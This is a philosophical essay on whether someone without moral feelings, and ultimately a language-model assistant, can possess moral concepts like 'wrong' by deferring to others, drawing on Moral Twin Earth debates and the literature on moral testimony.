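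New cases therefore test understanding much better than old verdicts do, as they would for psychopaths too. But failing the test shows only that the pure deferrer hasn't mastered the concept. If McDowell is right, a deferrer who knows only neutral facts and past verdicts will keep having to ask the community whether the word applies to new cases.

### Whether the missing pattern has to do with feeling

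The deferrer in the example had learned the farmers' verdicts but not their reasons, which is unusual because most newcomers hear people argue. If a farmer had complained that a neighbour "counts those lambs as if he'd made them himself", the deferrer might have worked out what to say about the barley. McDowell's argument doesn't rule this out. It implies that there may be no neutral pattern to learn, but the farmer's complaint describes an evaluative pattern, and people can learn those from what others say.

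Koons makes a related objection. He grants that moral concepts may be shapeless, but says this shows only that people need the concept of cruelty to see what cruel acts have in common, not that they need any particular feeling. He compares cruelty with belief. Very different kinds of machine might all have beliefs and have nothing else in common, yet nobody thinks we need a special emotion to apply the word "belief".

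Väyrynen goes further and argues that the difficulty of projecting from neutral descriptions isn't specific to values. Even "horse" is notoriously hard to define without relying on the concept of a horse. We probably can't say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, and he doesn't count "painful" as evaluative. Biologists classify some bodily structures by their role in development, and such a structure can keep its role when the genes underneath it change, so these classifications may follow no pattern at the level of genes.

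A follower of McDowell could welcome these examples, since McDowell thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire when they learn the practice. Väyrynen replies that shapelessness then shows nothing special about ethics, beyond some general resistance to reducing one kind of classification to another. That seems right, so to conclude from shapelessness that the affectless judge can't project "wrong", one also needs the premise that only feeling reveals the evaluative pattern. Sentimentalists may believe this, but they need a separate argument for it, such as one based on the emotional conditions that some of them place on the concept of the disgusting. How well a system trained only on text can project moral words is partly an empirical question.

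Koons imagines a concept that outsiders can't apply to new cases at all. In his example, humans occasionally do something that makes every Martian nearby run away screaming and kill themselves, and no human can see what these acts have in common. He thinks that if a Martian warned a human in time, the human would be obliged to take the warning seriously. She would have an excellent reason to defer, but the warning wouldn't help her recognize the next such act.

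### Does imagination draw on feeling?

The anthropologist has never feared the farmers' god, but she has probably resented a guest who took her hospitality for granted. If she draws on that resentment to imagine how the farmers feel about the barley, she is like a sighted person imagining a shade she has never seen. The affectless judge would be more like someone blind from birth, so the anthropologist's success would be no evidence that the judge could do as well.

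Perhaps understanding the point of a concept doesn't require imagining any feelings. In an example Koons reports from Gopal Sreenivasan, a tribe believes itself superior to everyone else and uses the word "plonk" partly to express its pride. To master the word, an outsider must know what part pride plays in its use, what the tribe is proud of and what it counts as an expression of pride. All of this is knowledge about pride, and someone who had never felt proud could learn at least some of it, as blind people learn why stop signs are brightly coloured.

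Koons also thinks that some real people understand moral concepts without having the moral feelings. He mentions Robert Harris, a murderer who knew that what he did was wrong but didn't care, and quotes Michael Stocker on successful scam artists and interrogators, who can know what matters to other people without having the relevant emotions. He adds clinical descriptions of obsessive patients who seemed cold but understood emotional depth in others, and of a psychopath who skilfully manipulated a prison psychologist.

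These examples are weaker than Koons suggests. People who seem cold may feel a lot, and a scam artist who exploits his victims' greed or shame has probably felt some of both. The psychopath's insight was apparently limited to what he needed at the time. Harris knew that murder is wrong, but few moral questions are more settled, so this shows only that he could repeat his community's verdict, not that he could reach a new one.

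Imagined feeling isn't always a good guide either. FitzGerald and Goldie describe a woman who expects to be disgusted if she sees someone clean a bathroom with an old national flag, but feels no disgust when she sees it. An anthropologist who relied on how she imagined the farmers would feel could make the same kind of mistake, while a colleague who had listened to their reasons might avoid it.

FitzGerald and Goldie think the anthropologist's unfeeling use of *pixapins* is a variation on the ordinary case, in which feeling accompanies the judgment, and that such variations couldn't exist without the ordinary case. This is compatible with deference, because the feelings could be other people's. An affectless judge could learn from them what they resent and why, and that might be enough for her to judge the barley case. She would have more trouble when the farmers felt sure that something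 was velm but couldn't say why. The anthropologist could then try to imagine what was bothering them, while the judge would have to wait until someone could explain it.

The anthropologist also has help that the judge lacks. She could learn "velm" quickly because she already understood gratitude and insolence from her own life. The affectless judge is an outsider to every community's moral outlook, including that of the community she grew up in. If someone explains "velm" to her in terms of insolence, she may have to rely on other people to understand insolence too.

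## Two communities that use "good" differently, and who sets its meaning

In 1952, R. M. Hare told a story about a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals and finds that they use the word "good", as he does, to commend people and what they do. He applies it to the meek and gentle. This surprises the cannibals, who apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) retell the story in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, without endorsing its stereotype of native peoples.

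The missionary and the islanders would correct an affectless woman who grew up on the island in opposite directions about how to use "good", a difficulty Putnam never had with "elm". If a word means whatever a group of speakers applies it to, her word would have no definite meaning until she sided with one group.

Hare thought the woman had no such choice to make. The missionary and the islanders disagree about whether collecting scalps is good, and he argued that they can disagree only if they mean the same thing by "good". Since they apply the word to such different people, he concluded that its meaning must come from its use to commend. On his view, the woman couldn't get the concept from anyone's list of good people and would have to commend things herself.

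### Why "good" may not work like "water"

Richard Boyd and other realists of the 1980s hoped to explain the meaning of "good" differently, by treating goodness as a natural property and "good" as a word like "water". Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, but people still call it "water". Most philosophers agree that the word refers to XYZ there and to H2O here, because those are the substances each group's use of it responds to. An Earthling who says that water is H2O and a Twin Earthling who says "water is XYZ" are both right.

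Boyd proposed that a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word roughly true of that property. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) quotes his examples, which include ways of recognising clear cases, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. If he is right, an affectless judge could refer to goodness much as Putnam referred to elms.

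Horgan and Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth as a counterexample. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes people there who use "good" and "right" to evaluate actions and institutions, normally act on these evaluations, and give them special weight in deciding what to do. Suppose Earthlings' use of "good" responds to whether an action maximises happiness, while Twin Earthlings' use responds to whether one could will the action as a universal law. An Earthling says it is good to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. If "good" worked like "water", both could be right. Horgan and Timmons think the two clearly disagree. They call a theory "chauvinistic" if it turns real disagreements into misunderstandings by tying a word's meaning too closely to one group's usage.

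Not everyone shares this intuition. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, defends moral realism and accepts that distant communities may not be disagreeing. He wonders whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs really disagreed over whether it is "permissible" to remove a sacrificial victim's heart. His doubt is reasonable, since it is hard to know what people so remote were thinking.

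The case against treating "good" like "water" can also be made with just one person. In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu imagines an astronaut who wakes up after a crash. An alien nurse tells her that she comes from one of two nearly identical planets. On one, overall happiness governs the use of moral words, and everyone has become a consequentialist. On the other, moral words are governed by treating people as ends in themselves. The nurse asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and the astronaut is sure it would be wrong. Then investigators discover that her ship came from the consequentialist planet, so the crash must have scrambled her moral judgment.

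Sinhababu thinks the discovery doesn't settle whether pushing the man is right, though it would have settled whether water is H2O or XYZ. In his other case, hierarchies of sex, class and race turn out to have influenced the use of "right" more than anything else in history, but nobody should conclude from this that racism is right. He also uses this case against the Schroeters' view that a word's reference depends on a whole tradition of thinkers, a view that worked well for Bert and arthritis. The Schroeters could perhaps reply that a tradition includes its reformers and its methods of self-criticism, so the strongest influence on usage need not determine what the word refers to.

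Sinhababu's astronaut has her own opinion, because pushing the man seems wrong to her. An affectless astronaut who had learned all she knew about wrongness from her neighbours might welcome the investigators' report as the answer. But if she thought the report settled the question, she would be using "wrong" for whatever governs her neighbours' use of the word, which is close to inverted-commas use. To mean what they mean by "wrong", she has to be able to wonder whether they are all mistaken.

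### How the two peoples could be talking about the same thing

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, accepts that the two peoples seem to disagree, but thinks the trouble comes from using scientific standards to decide which things are of the same kind. Two samples of liquid can both be drinkable, or both have been collected in a bucket, without both being water. The similarities that matter for "water" are those that chemists recognise, whereas for "good", he argues, they are the ones that matter according to the best moral theory. "Good" therefore refers to a moral kind, whose members may have little in common scientifically.

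Whether Twin Earthlings are talking about goodness then depends on whether their use of "good" responds to things that really are good, and it may do so even if those things differ in every other way from the good things on Earth. Utilitarians, egalitarians and followers of John Rawls, for example, apply "just" to different institutions. We take them to have rival theories of justice because we think they all arrived at their criteria by responding to examples of justice. Similarly, the islanders' use of "good" may respond to courage, which is good, although they are badly mistaken about scalps.

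Sayre-McCord finds some support for this view in how people react to the examples. A hedonist, who thinks being good is the same thing as being pleasant, should say that a community that uses "good" in response to something other than pleasure isn't talking about goodness. People who find this hard to believe tend to reject hedonism too.

Sayre-McCord's view also avoids the conclusion that racism could be right, since no good moral theory would recognise racial hierarchy as a moral kind. But if hierarchy really governed her community's word, the dissenter in Sinhababu's story might have no word for rightness with which to protest. Sayre-McCord can answer that ideology and self-interest often distort people's use of a word without changing its reference, and that the dissenter's own use may respond to rightness even if most people's doesn't.

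Väyrynen thinks Boyd's original theory can handle Moral Twin Earth without this revision, because Boyd required more than a causal connection. Roughly, "good" refers to goodness only if at least some people are fairly good at finding out what is good, and what they say reflects this. Suppose the two peoples continue to think about morality without bias. If their views converge, they were probably talking about the same property, as Horgan and Timmons want. If their views never converge, at least one people must not be getting closer to the truth about goodness. Väyrynen argues that they must then differ in the role they give the word, in how much truth they started with, or in how reliably they reason. Once we imagine such a difference, it is no longer clear that both are talking about goodness.

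Mark van Roojen's *Knowing Enough to Disagree* (2006) offers another way to explain how two communities could be talking about the same thing. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, cites it for the proposal that normative properties are the most natural ones, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world and aren't arbitrary groupings. If words tend to refer to such properties, both communities could refer to goodness while applying "good" to rather different things, and they could disagree about goodness without knowing very much about it.

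Clarke-Doane objects that naturalness can't settle what to do. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities have different words for "tasty", and one community's word happens to pick out a more natural property because the food they like contains a particular chemical element. Nobody would infer that this community has better taste. Clarke-Doane argues that even if we knew which property "ought" refers to, we could still ask whether to act on it or on the property that interests our twins. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects moral facts to settle what to do, but van Roojen's proposal could still explain how the two communities that use "good" differently can disagree.

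### How they could disagree without meaning the same thing

All these replies are meant to show that the missionary and the islanders can refer to the same property. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow argue that people can disagree even if they refer to different properties. They defend analytic naturalism, on which "obligatory" refers to whatever property best fits the role that people's shared moral thinking gives the word. That role includes connections with blame, motivation and reasons for action.

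In one version of Moral Twin Earth, Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory. Kano, who comes from a world with a similar but different shared morality, says that it isn't. Even if each speaks truly about a different property, they disagree about people's reasons for giving. Sonya will infer that people usually have especially weighty reasons to give, apart from self-interest, and Kano will infer that they don't. In a simpler example, Kano says it is fine to torture "conscious" beings for fun, but in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". He and Sonya have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree about torturing people.

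The reply is persuasive as long as the two share the concept of a reason. Elliott and Isserow argue that even if they don't, two such similar ways of thinking about reasons would still lead to conflicting claims about the rest of the world. This seems less convincing, because the missionary and the islanders might agree about everything that happens when someone takes a scalp, including how the victim's family feels, and differ only over whether to do it.

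The part of their paper most relevant to the affectless judge is its account of concept possession. They say that having a concept means being able to distinguish situations where it applies from situations where it doesn't. Sonya can acquire Kano's concept by learning how his moral properties are supposed to relate to one another and to everything else, without adopting his morality. The judge could apparently learn the role of "wrong" in the same way, including its connection with guilt, since she can know that people feel guilty about their wrongs without feeling guilty herself. She would then need other people only as teachers. A sentimentalist will reply that her knowledge of "wrong" would be like Mary's knowledge of colour vision before she leaves her room.

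Plunkett and Sundell give another explanation of how people can disagree while meaning different things. In what they call metalinguistic negotiation, speakers argue about how to use a word by using it in competing ways. Suppose a school has money for sports, and two parents argue about whether chess is a sport. They may agree on every fact about chess and mean slightly different things by "sport", but their argument still matters because it could affect whether chess gets funding. Perhaps the missionary and the islanders are also promoting their own uses of "good", usually without realising it. Plunkett and Sundell don't insist that every moral dispute is of this kind, but they argue that an impression of disagreement doesn't by itself show that people mean the same thing.

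If the missionary and the islanders are negotiating over what "good" means, the woman who grew up among them has no single meaning to inherit. She could start with either group's meaning and later join the argument about which to keep. But negotiation can't fully explain why moral questions stay open, because, as Sinhababu points out, his astronaut is thinking to herself and isn't negotiating with anyone.

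### Whether moral words have experts

Putnam's division of linguistic labour works for "elm" because almost everyone agrees that botanists know about elms. People don't agree in this way about who the moral experts are. For example, the missionary is a professional teacher of morality, but the islanders think he has right and wrong reversed.

Competent speakers also don't treat correction as settling what "wrong" means. Bert gave up his belief that he had arthritis in his thigh when he learned the definition of arthritis. Suppose a dictionary defined "wrong" as "forbidden by the customs of one's society". A woman who thought it wrong of her society to marry off girls of twelve would read this, keep her belief, and think the definition was mistaken.

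Sayre-McCord thinks morality and science differ only in degree on this point. People are less willing to recognise others as experts about morality, but in both areas they adjust their use of words to what they take to be the best theory. So if someone would change how she applies "just" on learning something morally important about the institutions she had called just, he takes that as a sign that she is using the word for a moral kind. That seems right, but it is deference to reasons and evidence more than to people. It could guide an affectless judge only as far as she can recognise what is morally important.

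A more direct answer follows from Sawyer's view that the facts, not the experts, fix correct use, so consulting an expert is only a way of learning it. Doctors disagreed for centuries about the nature of fevers, but their patients could still think about fevers. Likewise, the lack of agreed moral experts may make it harder to find out what is wrong, but it doesn't prevent anyone from thinking about wrongness.

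Sawyer thinks the comparison with science holds only in part. People can grasp a concept incompletely because they don't know something's underlying structure, lack expert knowledge, or hold an unusual theory. She thinks only the last two plausibly apply to morality. So a person can be ignorant of what wiser people know, as Bert was ignorant of medicine, even if wrongness has nothing like a chemical formula for specialists to discover.

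Still, the facts alone can't explain why an affectless judge's word "wrong" refers to wrongness and not to causing pain or breaking rules. Her word is probably connected to wrongness through other people's use of it, as the psychopath's is. This division of linguistic labour is modest, because those people don't decide what is wrong and she can disagree with any of them about it.

### If the community's feelings help to fix the reference

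Some sentimentalists can't accept all of Sawyer's view, because she takes moral properties to be independent of what anyone feels. If "wrong" refers to whatever makes ordinary members of the community feel guilty or angry, as "red" may refer to whatever looks red to ordinary perceivers, then those members' feelings help determine the word's correct use. Anyone with ordinary feelings would then be an expert the affectless judge could consult.

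But this brings back the problem of Moral Twin Earth. The islanders are proud of their scalps, so their word "wrong" would refer to something that doesn't include taking scalps, and they could not disagree with the missionary about whether taking scalps is wrong. Sean Holland extended this argument, which is Horgan and Timmons's, to theories that compare values with colours. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that his extension depends on choosing a theory that explains moral value *directly* by people's responses. A less direct theory might use people's responses to explain what counts as a harm, and then explain wrongness partly in terms of harm.

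A sentimentalist can also say that an act is wrong if guilt and anger would be *fitting*. The community would supply the emotions but would not decide what merits them. The missionary and the islanders could disagree about whether a man should feel guilty about his scalps, and the islanders' pride would not settle the question. This version is more compatible with Sawyer's view, provided there are facts about which emotions are fitting. The affectless judge may still need other people for the concept of guilt, but she can argue with them about when guilt is fitting.

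The remaining difficulty is that communities may connect moral judgments with different emotions. In *Building bridges with words*, Warren (2018) imagines Adam, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Amy, who denies it. If Adam means that guilt and resentment are fitting, and Amy comes from a culture where moral judgments are about shame, they are talking past each other. Allowing moral judgments to be about any of several emotions would bring back Merli's demand to say what makes an attitude moral.

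Warren prefers to explain what moral claims mean by what justifies making them and what follows from them. Adam might support his claim by saying that animals can suffer, and conclude that he should become a vegan. Warren admits that people differ in these inferences too. He suggests that whether Adam and Amy mean the same thing depends on the practical purposes that moral talk and talk about meaning serve for us. The affectless judge could share many of those purposes, because she also has to settle with her neighbours what they may do to one another.

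### A community in which everyone defers

Suppose that nobody in a certain town has ever felt guilt or moral anger, and that everyone there means by "wrong" whatever the others mean. When a woman asks the man next door whether it is wrong to open her neighbour's letters, he sends her to the next house, and the people there send her on to another. If people can have moral concepts by deference only when others don't need to defer, it is unclear how anyone in this town could have them.

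On a theory that ties "wrong" to the community's actual feelings, the word refers to nothing in this town, or at best to whatever the townspeople happen to repeat. Appealing to what they would feel if they acquired moral feelings doesn't help, because they could acquire many different ones, and nothing about them now favours guilt about opened letters over guilt about closed ones. The fittingness version does no better. Even if guilt would be fitting for someone who opened the letters, nothing connects the town's word with guilt, since everyone also relies on everyone else for the meaning of "guilt". If the town had inherited the word from ancestors who did feel guilt, their past use could still determine what it refers to.

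Realists don't require moral feelings, but the town fails on Boyd's realist theory too. As Väyrynen explains it, Boyd's condition requires somebody to be fairly good at finding out what is good. The same should hold for "wrong", and nobody in the town is finding out what is wrong. Deference can't make up for this, because it can only spread accurate use of a word from people who already use it accurately. Sayre-McCord describes a similar case, in which a people apply "justice" strictly to whatever conforms to their existing rules, none of which is even approximately just. He thinks they are talking about what is socially approved, even though the word guides their actions.

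Now suppose the townspeople stop sending each other next door and begin to investigate. They still feel no guilt or anger, but they notice that people whose letters have been opened stop confiding in their friends. They ask whether someone who opens another person's letters would accept the same treatment, and they revise some of their rules. A realist could say that their use of the word has begun to respond to wrongness. A sentimentalist who requires feelings somewhere in the community would deny it. So realists and sentimentalists can agree about a town that only defers and still disagree about this one. Even a realist might expect the investigators to miss many wrongs, if people often notice wrongs by getting upset about them.

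The parasitism argument shows less than it may seem to about a single affectless judge in an ordinary community. The members of a community can't all have a concept by deference, but it doesn't follow that none of them can. The judge's neighbours feel guilt and anger, and these feelings guide their use of "wrong". If the feelings also help determine what the word refers to, they can do so when she uses it too. If realism is true, she depends on somebody being able to find out what is wrong, and she may be one of the people who can.

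The argument does show that her dependence could become a problem if too many people were like her. Suppose nine-tenths of a town had no moral feelings. Doctors are a small minority, but their use of "arthritis" prevails because other people accept their corrections. The same could happen with "wrong" if the unfeeling majority kept accepting corrections from the rest. But if they mostly corrected one another, and came to treat the verdicts they had already heard as final, "wrong" might gradually come to mean "against the town's rules". As with "Madagascar", this could happen without anyone noticing.

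## Accepting a moral verdict on someone else's word

In Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes her because she knows that this friend is usually reliable. Many philosophers find Eleanor's behaviour odd, although they would see nothing odd in her asking the same friend about train times.

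Unlike the affectless judge, Eleanor doesn't rely on anyone for the meaning of "wrong". She has presumably felt guilt and anger as often as most people, and she needed the concept of wrongness to ask her question. So Eleanor has the concept, whatever her problem is. If the affectless judge's only problem were the same as Eleanor's, that would be no reason to deny that the judge has the concept too.

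The friend gives Eleanor a verdict without a reason. Philosophers call this pure moral testimony. If the friend had said only that pigs feel pain much as dogs do, and Eleanor had drawn her own conclusion, hardly anyone would object. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, gives an even purer case. A man asks a friend about her weekend, and she says her cousin did something immoral but is interrupted before she can say what. If he believes her, he believes that an act was wrong without knowing what it was.

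In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about directions. A user who can't decide whether to eat a steak types in the question and believes the answer. Howell thinks something about this user would be less than ideal even if everyone knew the app was reliable, so the problem can't just be the risk of trusting an unreliable source.

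### Understanding why eating meat is wrong

Hills thinks Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but that she doesn't understand why. Suppose it is wrong because it makes animals suffer. According to Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, a person who understands this judges that eating meat is wrong for that reason, and in the right circumstances she can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong
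- explain it in her own words
- conclude from the animals' suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong
- draw a similar conclusion from similar facts, for instance about eggs from caged hens
- give the suffering as the reason, if she starts from the fact that eating meat is wrong
- give the right reason in the similar case, if she starts from the fact that buying the eggs is wrong

Eleanor has only the verdict, so she may not know what to say about the eggs. A longer answer from her friend might not be enough either, because she could memorise "animals suffer" and still not know what to say about oysters. Hills compares understanding to know-how, which people usually acquire by practice. For example, people can't ride a bicycle just because someone has told them how.

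A person can also understand without knowing. In an example from Hills's *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015), someone reads in an otherwise very inaccurate textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths, and correctly concludes that he was evil. She doesn't know that he was evil, because her source is so poor, but she could understand why he was.

Hills values understanding partly because it lets people act for the right reasons. Suppose a man's dying friend asks him to help her end her life, and he does whatever his parish priest says is right. If the priest is correct, the man does the right thing, but he can't do it for the reasons that make it right, because he doesn't know them.

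Hills also distinguishes understanding why a claim is true from understanding the claim. A person can understand the sentence "that remark was unkind" without knowing what was unkind about the remark. This is why Eleanor can have the concept of wrongness but lack moral understanding. The two kinds of understanding can't be entirely independent, though, because the ability to judge new cases was also a test of whether someone had mastered the word "velm". Eleanor lacks the abilities Hills describes, but only on the subject of meat. Someone who lacked them on every moral subject would be more like the woman who thought arthritis was a Greek island.

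### What a verdict doesn't pass on

Howell argues that deferrers must lack something besides understanding. His character Urkel has a deep knowledge of moral theory but no moral intuitions, so nothing ever just strikes him as wrong. He asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and from the answers he can work out and explain everything else. Ursula is bad at explaining anything, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should. Howell thinks that only Urkel has understanding, but that Ursula has something admirable that he lacks.

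One might reply that Urkel doesn't really understand, since his explanations end with things the app told him. Howell answers that everyone's explanations end somewhere, and that it isn't clear that people whose explanations end with an intuition understand their basic judgments any better.

On Howell's own account, deferred beliefs fit badly with a virtuous character. A generous person believes that she ought to give, is inclined to give and is glad when she does, and each of these supports the others. A belief that rests on someone else's word lacks this support. A man who is indifferent to opera can believe a critic who tells him that *Aida* is a great work, and still have no wish to hear it. Someone might likewise learn from the app that suffering is bad, yet not mind it. Howell says that even psychopaths could get justified moral beliefs from the app, but that they would still have something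 wrong with them. He is criticising the person, not the act of deferring, and he thinks a sociopath should often defer.

He thinks relying on one's own past judgment is no better. If a man with moral amnesia discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, and relies on that judgment, he would have a belief that no longer fits his character. The bookkeeper who lost moral feeling after brain surgery is better off than this man because she remembers her reasons. But remembering that she once felt guilty may not help her care now.

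Hills replies that beliefs people form for themselves can be just as isolated. Someone might see for themselves that helping the needy is right and not care very much. This seems correct, and it applies even more strongly to the affectless judge, whose moral beliefs would be cut off from feeling even if she had reached them all by her own reasoning.

Fletcher argues that deferring seems odd because moral sentiments are hard to acquire from pure testimony. A person who hears only that Colin is admirable may believe it, and perhaps even know it, but she won't admire him, because people admire someone for something and she knows nothing else about him. A person who has a sentiment also feels that its object deserves it, and sentiments are harder to revise than beliefs. If Eleanor felt no guilt about eating sausages yesterday, her friend's verdict alone probably won't make her feel any.

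Whether Eleanor has judged that eating meat is wrong depends on what a moral judgment is. If it consists wholly or partly of a sentiment, she can hardly have done so, and Prinz would have to class her with Frank, who condemned marijuana but felt nothing about it. If it is a belief that guilt or resentment would be fitting, she can form it from testimony, but her feelings won't match it. On either view she has the concept of wrongness, because she can still use it to judge lying or theft in the ordinary way.

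The oddness of moral deference supports sentimentalism to some extent, since Fletcher argues that realists who see no connection between moral judgments and sentiments will have the most trouble explaining it. But David Enoch, who defends deferring, also uses emotions to explain the oddness. *Moral Deference* points out that the emotions related to moral judgments concern the particular things that are good or bad, not goodness or badness in the abstract. For example, a kind person minds what happens to the pig, not merely that something wrong has happened. Emotions could matter in this way without being part of the judgment, let alone part of the concept.

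Fletcher points out that nobody finds it odd to take someone's word that "soñoliento" is Spanish for sleepy. This example supports the affectless judge less than it might seem, because a student of Spanish already has the concept of sleepiness.

### When deferring is the responsible thing to do

Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong. If someone else is more likely to be right about a moral question, deferring to her can be required, not just permissible.

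Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that people accept a moral verdict on someone else's word whenever they take moral advice. In one example, Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, to pay more towards their wedding. They worry that self-interest is affecting their judgment, so they ask a friend they trust. Sliwa adds that reconsidering the question after the friend has answered might only give them a chance to talk themselves out of her advice.

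She says Eleanor's case seems odd because eating meat is controversial. Another friend, just as reliable in general, might have told Eleanor the opposite. Taking one friend's word on it is as unreasonable as believing one of several disagreeing experts about whether a painting is a real Monet. Other cases seem odd because of what the person doesn't know. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child has something badly wrong with him, but since he doesn't know the answer, he is right to phone.

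Howell's app is a harder case for Sliwa, because if everyone knew it was reliable, controversy would be no reason to distrust it. She would presumably say that Eleanor could then accept its verdict on meat without doing anything wrong. That seems right about what Eleanor should do, and Howell could agree, since he says only that Eleanor would be better off not needing the app. Hills also accepts that some people should defer, for example because they lack experience or weigh values badly. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether the affectless judge should ask for moral advice than about what she would still lack after taking it.

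### What an affectless judge could get from other people

The judge might have the concept of wrongness, true moral beliefs, moral knowledge or moral understanding, and deference doesn't help equally with all four.

Accepting verdicts can't give her the concept, because she needs it to understand the verdicts. If other people help her have the concept, that is because she defers to them about meaning, as Bert did. Sliwa describes Anna, who often can't tell whether an email is rude and asks a friend. Sliwa says Anna has the concept of rudeness but applies it coarsely. Howell must likewise think psychopaths have moral concepts, or they couldn't get moral beliefs from his app. Hills doesn't list feeling as a requirement for having a moral concept. But none of them argues that someone can have a moral concept without feeling, and a sentimentalist could accept what Sliwa says about Anna and reject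 what Howell says about psychopaths. Fletcher's claim about testimony is compatible with either position.

A person can easily get true moral beliefs by deferring to someone who is right. Howell, Hills, Sliwa and Enoch don't require her to have any feeling to do this. Fletcher discusses theories that make sentiment part of moral judgment. On those theories, she could get at most the part that is a belief, and if moral judgments are only sentiments, she couldn't get even that.

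Hills, Howell and Sliwa also agree that testimony can pass on moral knowledge, and Fletcher thinks it can if moral judgments are beliefs about which sentiments are fitting. None of them says that the recipient must have the feelings, but she does need a reliable source. Sliwa compares people who are ignorant of basic moral truths to someone with severe colour-blindness, who can ask almost anyone about colours because almost everyone sees them better. Asking almost anyone would work for the affectless judge only if most of her neighbours are right about morality. If she grew up among Hare's cannibals, it would lead her to collect scalps eagerly. Howell suggests that a person can check an adviser's answers to questions she can already answer and then trust him on others, but the judge could do this only if she could answer some moral questions for herself.

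Understanding is the hardest of the four to get from a bare verdict, though conversation can help. Sliwa notes that a friend can tell you an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, and *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. None of the abilities Hills lists is an ability to feel. So an affectless judge who had read and argued about farming for years could understand why eating meat is wrong much better than Eleanor does, even if the judge grasped the concept of wrongness less fully.

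Sliwa later argued in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's definition is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. Someone whose classmates humiliated her may see what is wrong with a joke that everyone else finds harmless. If she sees it partly because she remembers how humiliation felt, the affectless judge might miss it, and an explanation might not fully make up for that.

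Even if the judge got all four from other people, Howell would say that she fell short of virtue, because her beliefs would not be connected with the right feelings. But Howell would then be assuming that she has moral beliefs, and therefore moral concepts.

Howell also doubts that anyone could defer about every moral matter. Deciding to defer seems to be a moral decision itself, and a person has to recognise a moral question before she can type it into the app. The affectless judge could learn to recognise some moral questions by listening to what other people argue about, noticing, for instance, that they worry about eating pigs but not parsnips.

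## Whether a language model means anything by the word "wrong"

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that she has read her sister's diary, and it replies that this was wrong. A judge who lacks moral feelings could give the same reply and, by deferring to her neighbours, mean by "wrong" what they mean. The argument that a machine could have moral concepts requires that the assistant can defer to people in the same way. Nobody doubts that the judge means something by most of her words, but some philosophers think the assistant means nothing by any of its words.

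The assistant runs on a language model, a large network of artificial neurons that developers first train on a vast amount of text. Given the start of a passage, the network assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. In later training, developers give the network examples of good answers. They also score its own answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from people who compare answers, from other models that imitate those people's judgments, or from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), this later training is effective only if the first stage used a large enough model.

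### A chatbot with a job to do

In 2021, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a system that deals only in text could have human concepts, depending on what it is for. His example is a medical chatbot that questions patients, reaches a likely diagnosis and recommends what to do. It succeeds only if it gets the patient's condition right, so it will probably build up a record of her symptoms. Part of that record will have the function of carrying the information that she has a rash. On the theory of representation Butlin accepts, something represents a rash because it has that function.

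By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020, only to continue texts in likely ways, so Butlin thinks it represented words such as "rash" and "skin" but not rashes or skin. Its score of about 64% on one trivia test doesn't show that it represented the world. It could name Richard I as the king before John simply because sentences to that effect are common, and a system that works like this will also repeat common misconceptions. Butlin argues that only the purposes that shaped a system determine what it represents. People can use GPT-3 to find things out about the world, but that isn't the purpose that shaped it, just as a brick doesn't get its shape from being used as a doorstop.

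To have concepts, a system must also be able to recombine its representations. If it can represent that a patient's ankle is swollen and her calf is red, it must be able to represent that her calf is swollen and her ankle is red. The medical chatbot would need this ability to handle unusual combinations of symptoms. It would also need to hypothesize that a patient has shingles before she has said anything that settles whether she does.

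Butlin then argues that the chatbot could share people's concepts by any of the routes that might explain how Bert has the concept of arthritis. It could accept correction, for example by changing its use of "tattoo" when a patient points out that the mark on her arm is only marker pen. It could treat its own representation of shingles and the patient's word "shingles" as obviously about the same thing. And it could track headaches by relying on patients to report them. The chatbot would have a doctor's textbook knowledge of headaches but no experience of pain. Butlin uses Ball's argument about red to show that it could still have the concept of a headache.

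### Whether today's assistants have such a job

An assistant starts out as a next-token predictor like GPT-3, but its later training may give it further purposes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting tokens, from further functions it may perform by predicting them, such as describing the world accurately. They argue that training on human feedback can help connect a model's representations with the world. In a later blog post, they add that models have since become more capable and are more often part of systems that use tools.

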